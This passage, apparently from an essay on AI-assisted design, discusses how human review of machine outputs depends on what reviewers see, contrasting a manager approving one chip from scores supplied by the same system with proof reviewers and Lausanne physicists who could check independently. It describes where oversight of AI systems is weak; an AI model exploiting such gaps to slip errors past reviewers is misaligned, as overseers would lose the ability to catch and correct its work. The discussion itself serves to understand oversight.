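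Human review therefore depends heavily on what the reviewer sees. A manager who approves one chip out of 10,000 candidates, using scores from the system that chose it, can hardly detect an error in those scores. The reviewers of the Riemann proof had an easier job, because they had only one line to read and independent programs to check the rest. Reviewing a machine's design similarly means reading the requirements and looking for what is missing. The physicists in Lausanne could do that because they knew what the coils were for and how much strain the tokamak could take, neither of which was in the objective.
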